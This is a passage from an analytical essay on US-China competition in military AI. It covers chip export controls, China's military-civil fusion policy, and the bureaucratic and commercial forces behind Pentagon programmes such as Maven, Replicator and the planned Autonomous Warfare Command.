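Rendall and colleagues focus more on whether China is in such a race at all. They see little sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and think that American talk of a race could provoke one. They also doubt that either country would start a preventive war over superintelligence now, partly because many leaders still regard it as science fiction. But they think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They recommend that the two countries share safety research even without a treaty, since neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

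None of this applies easily to the AI that the two armies are buying today. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because the technology will be everywhere and its military uses will be hard to identify. They suggest separate agreements for particular systems, such as autonomous drones.

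## Export controls and the difficulty of telling civilian AI from military AI

The same Nvidia processor can train a shopping assistant or a program that picks out targets, and nothing about the chip shows which it is used for. In October 2022 the United States began requiring companies to get a licence to sell the most advanced chips to anyone in China, whether or not the buyer had a known link to the PLA.

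The security dilemma works somewhat differently when states fear a chip or an AI model. In *Conscious Decoupling*, Lim and Ferguson describe a "technology security dilemma", in which each side is alarmed by the other's steps in technology rather than weapons. Their main example, from 2019, was chips. China imported about 90 percent of the chips it needed. To end that dependence, Beijing put billions into its own industry, bought foreign firms and, according to Washington, stole designs. Washington blocked acquisitions and barred American companies from supplying ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. By some accounts, ZTE would have collapsed if President Trump had not lifted its ban after three months. Beijing then pushed harder for self-sufficiency, which renewed American alarm.

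In a classic arms race each side builds its own weapons. Chipmaking is spread across many countries, and Kot points out that a government can therefore also hold a rival back by refusing to sell to it. It's unclear whether such a refusal is defence or attack, because it keeps a country's technology out of enemy weapons but also damages the rival's industry.

Subsidies can start the same spiral. Elsa Kania and Adam Segal, in a chapter of *After Engagement*, edited by deLisle and Goldstein (2021), describe a "techno-security dilemma" in which one country's efforts to promote innovation provoke new efforts in the other. The White House said the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chipmaking in the United States, would lower costs, create jobs and "Counter China".

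Someone also has to decide that a civilian technology is a threat. Lupovici (2021), in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*, argues that the people who call it a threat help to create the dilemma. They use the danger to win support for measures against the rival, and the rival's response makes everyone more insecure. Political scientists call this securitisation. *Security-defence nexus in flux* (2023), an article on Dutch technology policy, suggests that labelling a technology "dual-use" and controlling its export can itself count as securitisation. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee questioned Huawei about its ties to the Chinese government and reported that the company had not given clear answers. The committee hadn't shown that Huawei's equipment was a weapon, but its report gave people a reason to treat the equipment as one, and American and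 foreign officials cited it for years afterwards.

That argument can be overstated, because fast chips can help design missiles. But it helps explain why governments react so differently to similar capabilities.

### Why suspicion falls on China and not Taiwan

Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips, but this worries Washington much less than China's progress does. Kot, in a master's thesis at Oxford, takes this as a sign that the technology alone can't explain American fear. Earlier writers mostly looked at the technology. Alan Hickey, an analyst at OpenAI, asked what goes into an AI model, what it can do, what its users want from it and where they deploy it. Kot also considers the political economy of the country that has the model.

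Kot thinks suspicion depends on how far private companies have to obey the state and how closely civilian and military industry are joined. If a government can order a company to hand over its technology, the company's peaceful intentions don't reassure anyone. If civilian and military factories share engineers, parts and research, technology can reach the army without an order. Kot uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily an outsider can separate civilian from military uses.

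If officials can't tell low-risk buyers from high-risk ones, they may ban sales to all of them. Suppose that selling a batch of chips brings the United States 1 unit of benefit but does 10 units of harm if the chips end up helping the PLA. The sale makes sense if the chance of that is below 10 percent. Now suppose half of China's buyers carry a 2 percent risk and the other half carry a 40 percent risk. Officials who can tell the two groups apart would sell only to the low-risk half. If they can't, each sale carries an average risk of 21 percent, so they would block them all, including those to low-risk buyers.

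### Military-civil fusion

China has made civilian and military buyers harder to tell apart, partly on purpose, through its policy of military-civil fusion. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, finds precursors of the policy under Deng Xiaoping in the early 1980s. Kot traces them to 1956, when Mao told the defence industry to pay attention to dual-use production.

Under Deng, technology moved mostly from the army into civilian industry. Arms factories started making consumer goods, and by the end of the 1990s civilian products made up more than 80 percent of the defence sector's output. Some of these businesses looked ordinary to foreigners. In 2005, the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group set up a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor. The venture's products reportedly included military-grade field switches for Chinese and Russian customers.

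By the 2000s the civilian sector was ahead in many technologies, so the PLA wanted them to flow from civilian to military use. Beijing formally allowed private firms to compete for defence contracts in 2005. Hu Jintao used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007, Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016, and a central commission began to oversee it the next year. Officials have since largely replaced the label with a broader one, the "integrated national strategic system".

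Xi also tightened the state's hold on business. A 2017 law requires any organisation or citizen to help with national intelligence work. State bodies have taken "golden shares", tiny stakes that carry outsized rights, in parts of several technology companies. A 1 percent stake let China's internet regulator put an official on the board of ByteDance's main Chinese company. He can reportedly veto what appears on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

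But the policy may have alarmed Washington more than its early results justified. According to official Chinese sources, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. This suggests that the policy began as more of a goal than a description of existing practice, though the figure is now a poor guide to AI because private companies have since become important suppliers of AI to the PLA.

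The United States also links its civilian and military industries. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in China's, and notes that Chinese planners studied the American system closely. American AI companies that once refused defence work now seek it. If his theory is right, Beijing should be suspicious of them for much the same reasons that Washington is suspicious of Chinese companies. He didn't test this, because his case study covers only American views of China.

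### Seventy years of American controls

Kot's main evidence is a history of American export controls, which he compares with changes in the Chinese economy. During the Korean War the United States imposed a total trade embargo on China, assuming that any gain to the civilian economy would eventually help the army. This was reasonable given Mao's planned economy. Washington kept sweeping restrictions in place until 1971.

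In the 1980s the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it sold the PLA torpedoes and artillery-locating radar and helped modernise its fighter jets. It hardly mattered then whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military.

The distinction between civilian and military buyers began to matter after the PLA crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989 and the United States banned arms sales to China. American companies still wanted to sell China computers and telecoms equipment, so the government tried to set different rules for each kind of buyer. Under a 1996 rule, a civilian customer in China could buy a computer rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for a military customer was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule confirmed that the two would be treated differently. In 2020 about $22.6 billion of American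 exports to China involved controlled dual-use technology, and 97.9 percent of it went without a licence.

This approach relied on the belief that Chinese business was separating from the state, which Kot thinks Americans accepted too readily. In 1998 China's premier, Zhu Rongji, tried to explain to former president George H.W. Bush that China was turning state firms into corporations, not privatising them. Bush reportedly dismissed the distinction, saying "we know what's going on".

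Under Xi, the sorting of civilian from military uses broke down. Kot traces this through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods. He collected every entry, used a language model to classify the official reason for each, and checked the doubtful cases by hand. In April 2025 the list held 1,065 Chinese entries, almost as many as Russia's 1,083 and more than the 185 for the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Most of the Chinese entries date from after May 2019, when the first Trump administration added Huawei.

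| Reason for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion of goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for 580 of the new entries, or 66 percent. Kot takes this as support for his theory, but it is weaker support than the raw increase suggests, because military use already accounted for 73 percent of these listings in 2019 and its share had slipped to 67 percent by 2025. The whole list grew nearly sixfold, and the military part grew slightly more slowly than the rest. Officials cited military-civil fusion by name in their reasons for listing only 175 Chinese entities, about one in six. Even Huawei's listing officially rested mainly on violations of sanctions against Iran, and the administration also wanted leverage in trade talks.

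A list of named companies is odd evidence that Washington can't tell companies apart, since adding a firm means claiming to know something about it. Kot answers that as the list grew, officials came to see the problem as a feature of the whole country. The government's knowledge of individual firms was also sometimes shaky. The Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on a separate list of Chinese military companies, then removed it after Xiaomi sued.

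### The limits of one case

A more basic problem with Kot's argument is that hostility could explain both the export controls and the suspicion of Chinese companies. A government that already fears China will restrict exports, and it will also tend to assume that every Chinese company works for the army. Kot raises this problem himself and says it could be settled by comparing two periods of equal hostility, with China's civilian and military sectors easier to separate in one than in the other. He doubts that two such periods exist.

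The mid-1990s come fairly close to a test of the theory. China's show of force against Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 made military relations much worse, yet the United States relaxed its computer controls in 1996, when Chinese firms seemed to be gaining independence. The case is weaker evidence for the theory because Washington had another good reason to relax the controls. The Western body that coordinated export controls had dissolved in 1994, and European firms were willing to sell whatever American firms refused to.

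Kot's measure of fear is also a problem. He uses the strictness of American export controls as a stand-in for how threatened Washington felt, which makes it hard to show that fear caused the controls. If a lobby had pushed them through for commercial reasons, his measure would record a rise in fear that hadn't happened. His history makes a plausible case that distinguishability mattered, especially in how officials designed the rules, but one country's policy towards one rival can't show how much it mattered.

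### The controls of 7 October 2022

The Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022 are the best test of the argument. They required licences to send advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. They also restricted what American citizens could do for Chinese chipmakers, and covered some foreign products made with American technology.

The department's official reason was that the PLA was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that advanced chips could speed up its planning and improve its autonomous systems. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, insisted that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China".

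But the controls also covered ordinary commercial chips, whereas earlier rules had covered chips designed or modified for military use. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, two specialists in export controls, explained that Washington now considered China's ability to make advanced chips a security risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". An update in October 2023 referred explicitly to military-civil fusion. As Kot's theory predicts, officials stopped trying to separate civilian buyers from military ones and restricted exports to China as a whole.

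The PLA's procurement requests give some support to the military rationale for export controls. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s, and in 2024 a PLA unit asked to rent time on a supercomputer with controlled Nvidia chips. The documents don't show how many chips the PLA received or how much it depends on them.

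Sixteen chips would fill about two servers, and export controls are unlikely to keep so few from a determined army. Controls have a better chance of slowing the civilian laboratories, which need thousands of chips, and McFaul and Bresnick argue that this is where controls help. The PLA has asked suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. Anyone can download those models, so regulators have no buyer to check.

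This makes the stated motive very hard for Beijing to verify. If the PLA gets its AI from civilian companies, weakening the PLA means holding back those companies. The United States could easily have written the same rule whether it wanted only to slow the PLA or to keep China poor.

### Containment and self-sufficiency

Three years before the 2022 controls, Segal (2019) described a consensus among Chinese officials and academics that American technology policy was a strategy of containment. He quoted Zhou Wen, a professor at Fudan University, who thought its "real intention" was to suppress China's high-tech industries. The new controls were unlikely to change that view. One industry expert told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

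China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the 2022 export controls and was one of the things that had alarmed Washington. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, estimates that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry through state funds since 2014. In 2016 Xi called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger". The controls gave Beijing a much better argument for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the result as a snowball effect, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

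Lim and Ferguson hoped that separation might eventually ease tensions, because American export bans would no longer threaten China if it made its own chips. That is less likely under the reasoning behind the 2022 rules, which is that a Chinese chip industry is a danger in itself. Self-sufficiency would then recreate the security dilemma by making China feel safer and the United States feel less safe.

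### A defence of primacy

A simpler explanation is that the United States wants to stay ahead and is using the PLA as a pretext. Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim argued in 2018 that a rising power has to innovate to catch up, and that the dominant power will try to cut off the rising power's supply of technology. *Clashes of techno-statecraft* (2024) describes both countries as pursuing technological superiority for prosperity, security and prestige.

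There is decent evidence that the October controls were meant to do more than limit China's military. Three weeks before them, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, calls technology the central front in the competition with China. Jon Bateman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote within days of the controls that they would block China from becoming "an advanced economic peer", at a cost out of proportion to the military concerns. American security concerns also extended beyond the battlefield. *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Bateman 2022) has separate chapters on spying, sabotage in a crisis and influence operations, as well as the military balance.

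Economic rivalry can also produce conflict without fear of a military threat. The United States clashed with Japan over technology and trade in the 1980s, when Japan was a close ally. Western governments now restrict Chinese electric cars, which have little military use apart from the data their sensors collect.

However, if primacy were the whole explanation, Taiwan's lead in chip production should bother Washington more than it does. Washington seems to care about primacy over a military rival, which makes the two explanations hard to distinguish, because a lead in chips protects both American forces and American companies.

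### Hawks and exporters

Both explanations treat the United States as a single actor, but Hugo Meijer's 2016 book *Trading with the Enemy* describes a struggle between camps in Washington. "Control Hawks" want to deny China technology, and a pro-trade camp wants to sell it. A third camp, "Run Faster", argues that selling can be good for security, because if foreign firms will supply China anyway, a ban only takes money from the American companies whose research keeps the American military ahead.

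The exporters have a lot at stake, since China accounts for 30 to 40 percent of American chip companies' revenue, according to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA doesn't need his company's chips and "simply can't rely" on them. The procurement notices suggest that parts of the PLA disagree, though many of the same notices also require domestic technology.

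Meijer's account explains changes in policy better than fear does, because fear of China has risen fairly steadily while the controls have tightened and loosened. It is less good at explaining why the hawks gained ground. They did so largely by talking about the PLA and military-civil fusion, and it helped them that the Chinese government had itself announced the fusion policy.

### The H200 decision

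In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration announced the widest controls yet, a framework that sorted every country into one of three tiers, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The second Trump administration dropped the framework that May, but it had already tightened the rules on China in April by restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to fit the earlier limits. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. In August the administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell such chips to China after all, in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

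In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The Commerce Department wrote a more flexible licensing policy into its rules the following month.

That sequence came from a change in the value the White House put on the sale, not from a change in its fear of the PLA. Military-civil fusion hadn't ended, and the PLA was still asking for American chips. Giving the US government a quarter of the price didn't make the chips any less useful to a weapons laboratory. In the invented example from earlier, raising the value of a sale from 1 to 3 raises the acceptable risk from 10 percent to 30. The average risk of 21 percent is then below the limit, so the ban is lifted even though the level of fear is the same.

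Security may still have mattered in the decision. "Run Faster" supporters can argue that the United States is better off if Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia rather than Huawei. Beijing seems to take that argument seriously, because it has issued guidance to limit Chinese laboratories' use of foreign chips even as Washington offers to sell more of them. It has good reason to be wary, since a president who restricted sales in April and allowed them in August can restrict them again. Lim and Ferguson proposed talks on mutual limits in the most sensitive industries. They also suggested that the United States could try to reassure China by accepting limits on its power to interrupt the supply, through an international body or an act of Congress.

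Congress has been moving in the opposite direction. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee prepared to discuss bills to tighten the controls. These were a few of the dozens of related measures that members had proposed but Congress had not passed. At the time, H200 chips could be sold to China under license, but not to the PLA. Those terms may not have lasted the year, because Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing in May and reports suggested that the chip restrictions could be part of the bargaining.

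## How offices, budgets and contractors keep American programmes growing

Rival camps compete over weapons buying, as they do over chip exports. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have programmes to protect, as do the offices around the defence secretary, and the members of Congress who provide the money often have a local factory or base to consider. In 1972 the political scientist Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, argued that foreign policy usually results from bargaining among such officials. Each sees a problem partly from the position of his or her own office, and the result may be a compromise that nobody would have chosen alone. Halperin later wrote that organisations give priority to their "essence", the work that their leading members think they exist to do, which for Air Force generals meant flying combat aircraft.

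Halperin watched one such bargain from inside the Pentagon. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed building a system to shoot down Soviet missiles because he expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and several powerful senators wanted the system. President Johnson had to keep working with both sides, and that September McNamara announced a smaller system to defend against China, which did not yet have a missile that could reach the United States. Two years later President Nixon kept most of the hardware but reassigned it to protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack.

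In 1975 Allison and Frederic Morris took the argument further by asking why particular weapons were designed as they were. They concluded that the causes lay mainly inside each country, whereas most analysts explained the Cold War arms race as action and reaction between the superpowers. In their account, a rival's behaviour can still matter because it helps some officials win arguments at home. For example, a general who already wants a new bomber has a stronger case after the Soviet Union displays one.

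The article *The Many Lines of Defense* attributes the Pentagon's weapons purchases to a shifting balance among the companies that build the weapons, the services that use them and the legislators who fund them. It rejects the idea that a unified military-industrial complex dictates these purchases, and also the idea that they follow directly from strategy.

### The follow-on imperative

James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, used the term "follow-on imperative" for a pattern he saw in aerospace contracts in *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972). When a big contractor's production line is about to run out of work, the Pentagon gives it a contract for a new weapon that is more advanced than the old one but similar enough for the same line to build. The Pentagon might also award a contract to rescue a company in trouble. General Dynamics lost so much money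 on the Convair 880 airliner that Kurth thought it needed the F-111 fighter-bomber contract to avoid bankruptcy.

Kurth made this argument to Congress in September 1977. In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), he named four production lines that were running out of work and predicted what new work they would get, or at least what their supporters would press for. The last column of the table adds what happened.

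| Production line | Work ending in 1977 | What Kurth expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell | B-1 bomber | The space shuttle, as partial compensation | President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981 |
| Boeing | Minuteman III missile | Either the MX missile or a cruise missile | Boeing won the air-launched cruise missile in 1980 |
| Lockheed-Georgia | Changes to the C-5A and C-141 transports | Pressure to turn the C-5A into a missile launcher | Lockheed lengthened the C-141s, then built new C-5s |
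| Vought | A-7 attack aircraft | Pressure to sell the A-7 abroad | Vought never won another new combat aircraft |

Three of the four lines got major new work that closely resembled their old work. This fits the theory fairly well, but the period was a poor test. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Reagan won the presidency promising to rearm, and a government motivated only by fear might have bought the same bombers and missiles. Vought also got no new aircraft to build, even in a boom, which suggests that the imperative is weaker than its name implies.

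Kurth himself came to think the theory had limits. In the 1960s the United States began developing MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a separate target. *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (Kurth, 1984) argues that the need to keep factories busy does not easily explain that decision, and that strategic and bureaucratic explanations do better. Kurth concluded that no single theory could explain American weapons buying.

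The imperative is probably weaker still for software. Kurth noted that aerospace companies had a poor record of switching to civilian products, which left them dependent on the next military order. Most AI companies already sell mainly to civilians and can move their engineers to other work. Drone makers are more like the old aerospace contractors. Anduril, founded in 2017 to sell autonomous weapons and the software that runs them, chose Ohio for a factory it expected to employ about 4,000 people. Once those jobs exist, the state's members of Congress will have a reason unrelated to China to care about the next drone contract.

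### Innovation from below and from above

Kurth explained why old programmes get successors. In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, Evangelista found that new kinds of weapon started in opposite places in the United States and the Soviet Union. He studied decisions about nuclear weapons, using sources ranging from designers' memoirs to Nikita Khrushchev's taped recollections.

In the United States, weapons programmes began with researchers in a company or a government laboratory who saw that something was technically possible and won over colleagues and military officers. Together they promoted it more widely, often by pointing to a foreign threat. An event abroad then gave them an opportunity, and senior leaders endorsed the weapon near the end. In the Soviet Union, a secretive hierarchy tended to stifle ideas from below. Leaders ordered a programme after they saw what foreigners were doing,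 and could then put whole industries to work on it. *How technology fuels the arms race*, an article in Technology Review, draws the same contrast and adds that the American process encourages people to see new technology as the surest guarantee of security.

If Evangelista is right, momentum can drive one side of an arms race while fear drives the other. American engineers and officers develop a weapon for their own reasons, Soviet leaders react to it, and the Americans then have the threat they need to justify the next weapon. China's response to the Third Offset looked somewhat similar, in that its leaders issued a national plan after an American announcement. But the comparison with the Soviet Union is weak because China has a large private AI industry, and ideas for military AI can come from there as well as from the Party's leaders.

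### What to expect if momentum is the cause

If bureaucratic momentum drives American military AI, spending on it would keep growing whether China speeds up or slows down. Officials would keep a programme after its original threat faded and justify it with another threat, as they did with the missile shield. Offices would outlive the job that justified them, perhaps under a new name.

Bureaucratic momentum can explain both growth and delay in military AI, which makes the theory hard to refute unless its supporters specify in advance which programmes have strong defenders. Organisations defend what they already have, and ten years ago the American services had crewed aircraft, ships and tanks but very little AI. Momentum should therefore have held military AI back at first, and should push it forward only once it has offices, careers and contracts of its own.

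### From Maven to Replicator

Project Maven was the first big American programme in the current wave of military AI. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who had promoted the Third Offset, set it up in April 2017. He justified it by a general need for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster to stay ahead of increasingly capable competitors. The year before, he had told the New York Times that the United States needed an edge over China and Russia that they could not easily copy. Maven's first task had little to do with either country. American drones were filming more video of the Islamic State than analysts could watch, and Maven's software picked out people and vehicles in it. The first version was in use in the Middle East by the end of 2017.

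Before Work backed Maven, the Defense Innovation Board had already urged the Pentagon to build up its AI research. The board was a group of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company. This sequence is close to Evangelista's American pattern, in which senior officials endorse an idea late and their endorsement hides its earlier promoters. Work was near the top of the Pentagon, which makes Maven look like innovation from above.

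When Google employees learned that the company was working on Maven, many protested and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract. Maven continued with other contractors, above all the data company Palantir, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and drone images, later took charge of most of it. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion.

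Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. A tool for watching video of insurgents was now being used in a war against a state. Bureaucratic momentum would predict this growth, but users also ask for more of a product when it works. Maven seems to have worked, so its history can't show whether momentum or usefulness drove the growth.

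In May 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, privately urged President Trump to create a national AI strategy, quoting an article by Henry Kissinger. The next month the Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through all the services, and its strategy cited heavy military investment by China and Russia. But the centre's early projects, which included software to predict when helicopter parts would fail and to map wildfires, had little to do with that rivalry. They were useful and fairly easy to start with.

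In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre with the department's data and digital-service teams to form a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Three years later it placed that office under Emil Michael, the head of research and engineering. The centre lasted only four years, but its purpose remained, and its function moved from one organisation to another. Each move gave the staff new superiors and new plans to write, which may well have slowed their work.

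Replicator was aimed much more clearly at China. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. By then, only hundreds had been delivered. Some of the systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make for the Pentagon to buy in large numbers. Replicator did get drones to the forces faster than the Pentagon's usual purchasing process, and officials learned which products could not be scaled up.

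### DAWG and the autonomous warfare command

After Replicator missed its target, DAWG absorbed it in late 2025. The Pentagon then requested a far larger budget for DAWG, but Congress has so far declined to provide the increase. Breaking Defense reported that Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" whose staff were working with companies and testing drones and the software that coordinates them. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force planning for the Joint Staff, told reporters that DAWG would not settle on one model and buy it forever. That job has no natural end, because there will always be new drones to test.

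DAWG was independent for well under a year. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth put nearly all the Pentagon's drone and autonomy programmes under one new manager, who answers to his deputy, and made DAWG part of the manager's office. The manager can stop a system from reaching troops, hire directly, and make the services move money between programmes, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026). The office's jobs are exempt from the department's hiring freezes and staff cuts. Everyone else in the department must clear drone plans with the office before talking to Congress.

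That last rule fits Allison and Halperin's account of bureaucratic politics. A service that loses an argument inside the Pentagon can often get the decision reversed by appealing to a sympathetic congressional committee, and Hegseth was trying to prevent that. The exemption from cuts is protection any office would want, and it will make this office harder to shrink if the threat recedes.

The Pentagon's stated reason was competition, though not specifically with China. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in the announcement that "adversaries collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year" (Seapower Magazine, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026).

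Three months later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would buy autonomous systems and work out how to fight with them. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, and drew the lesson from Ukraine that the side with a system built to adapt wins, whichever drones it has. The command would have some of the powers of a military service. Hegseth also ordered new career tracks for specialists in autonomy.

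The stated threat has thus changed several times in nine years, from capable competitors in general (with the Islamic State as the first target) to China's advantage in numbers, and then to drones from any country and the example of Ukraine. This could repeat the pattern of the missile shield, or it could be ordinary learning. The war in Ukraine has provided several years of evidence that cheap drones work, and a sensible military would change its arguments in response. Neither the security dilemma nor bureaucratic momentum is needed to explain why militaries adopt weapons that work.

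Bureaucratic politics more easily explains what happened in the services. The Navy had created its own development centre for robotic systems just before Hegseth's speech (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). In October the Army turned its Futures and Concepts Command into a Futures and Autonomy Command (Myers, 2026, *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*). Each service will also have its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A reform meant to bring scattered efforts together has therefore created a new headquarters in every service as well as one at the top.

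The command itself does not exist yet. In a memo of 30 November, the two leaders of the project to create it set a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations and promised to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. They also planned to consult Congress, which has to authorise a new combatant command, by the end of December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under the memo Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation. The military could then set up most of the organisation before Congress authorises it.

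If the plan succeeds, military autonomy will have a four-star general, a career path and supporters in each service, none of which it had in 2017. That may make bureaucratic momentum a better explanation of American military AI in the next decade than in the last one.

### What the companies want

Paul Lushenko and Keith Carter, who study military technology, think commercial interest already explains a good deal. In a 2024 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they argued that technology entrepreneurs and their investors were creating a new military-industrial complex. These entrepreneurs and investors promote the idea that AI will transform war, and they profit when the Pentagon believes it. Lushenko and Carter thought the enthusiasm far exceeded the evidence about what AI does on a battlefield.

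Entrepreneurs have access to the Pentagon. At the event where he announced the new command, Hegseth also launched Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies that American forces will need in future wars. Its directors are Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models; Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, who attended the event as a special guest; and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. Musk and Luckey are therefore advising the Pentagon on technologies that companies they run or helped found could sell to it.

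Companies also use the fear of China when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not use copyrighted work. OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits from newspapers and authors at the time. When AI workers call for slower development, people in the industry and the administration often reply "What about China?", as *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) recounts.

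Nvidia and Anthropic use the same fear to support opposite policies. Nvidia argues for selling chips to China, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has no chips to sell, argues against it. Each position suits the company's commercial interest, but that doesn't make it false or insincere, and a firm's interest can coincide with the nation's.

Almost nobody has systematically tested whether companies drive the Pentagon's adoption of military AI. A researcher would need cases in which commercial pressure and military need favoured different decisions, to see which the Pentagon followed. Contracts, donations and seats on advisory boards show only that companies sought influence and that the Pentagon bought from them. It might have bought the same things anyway. AI contracts are also small compared with those for ships and aircraft, whose makers have lobbied for much longer and often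 want the same money.

Google left Maven for its own reasons, and the Pentagon went ahead with other suppliers. This suggests that demand for the software did not depend on one seller, though sellers as a group may still have helped to create it.

### When the organisations slow AI down

American organisations have often delayed autonomous weapons, which is the best evidence against momentum as an explanation for growth. The services have protected crewed aircraft for decades. In 2008 Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, wanted more surveillance drones over Iraq and Afghanistan and complained that getting them out of the Air Force was "like pulling teeth". In 2013 the Navy landed an experimental jet-powered drone, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier. Some in Congress and the Pentagon wanted it to lead to a stealthy unmanned bomber, but the Navy ended up with the MQ-25 Stingray, a drone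 that refuels crewed fighters.

The Navy needed tankers because it was using up its fighters by making them refuel each other. But the MQ-25 also extends the reach of Navy pilots, whereas a long-range unmanned bomber might have replaced some of them. The Air Force's most important new drone, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, will also fly alongside crewed fighters. Hegseth's reorganisation left both aircraft with their services because, as Scanlon notes, the new drone office has no authority over the largest acquisition programmes. The office got the small drones, the boats and ground robots, and the software that guides them.

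In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue instead that beliefs mostly explain why the United States invested so much in remotely piloted aircraft and much less in some other kinds of unmanned weapon. Some people in the military and the Pentagon believed that technology was about to revolutionise war. Others cared most about keeping Americans out of danger, and each service had its own idea of what its members should be doing. Weapons did better when they fitted these beliefs and had a well-placed person to argue for them.

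This differs from Allison and Halperin's account, and the difference matters for the Air Force. A general who rejects a drone to save the budget for fighters is defending an interest, and more money might change his mind. If he rejects it because he sincerely believes that good judgement in combat needs a pilot, more money won't sway him much, but a war in which drones do well might. Beliefs also help to explain why officers in the same office disagree. But they are harder to observe than budgets, and a belief that protects an officer's own career is hard to tell from self-interest.

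A steady reaction to China explains little in either account. If fear of the PLA had driven American choices, the Navy would have had a strong case for the long-range bomber, because Chinese missiles were making it dangerous for carriers to sail close enough to use shorter-range aircraft. The Navy chose the tanker even though this threat was real and well known.

Replicator's delays were less deliberate. The programme had a named enemy, a deadline and the support of the Pentagon's second-ranking official, but it still fell far short of its target of thousands of drones. Factories couldn't make some of the drones fast enough, and software that lets drones from different companies work together is hard to write. Supply shortages slow the spiral described in the last two sections just as resistance does, because a rival has less to fear when fewer drones are delivered.

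Congress has slowed the funding. Hurst gave three reasons for putting so much of the drone request into reconciliation: the Pentagon would have longer to spend the money, some items were one-time increases, and the technology was changing fast. This was a strange choice for an office that wanted to last, and the Senate's appropriators objected to it. Officials may have been betting that Congress would keep paying once the drones and factories existed, but they would have needed the first payment to create that momentum.

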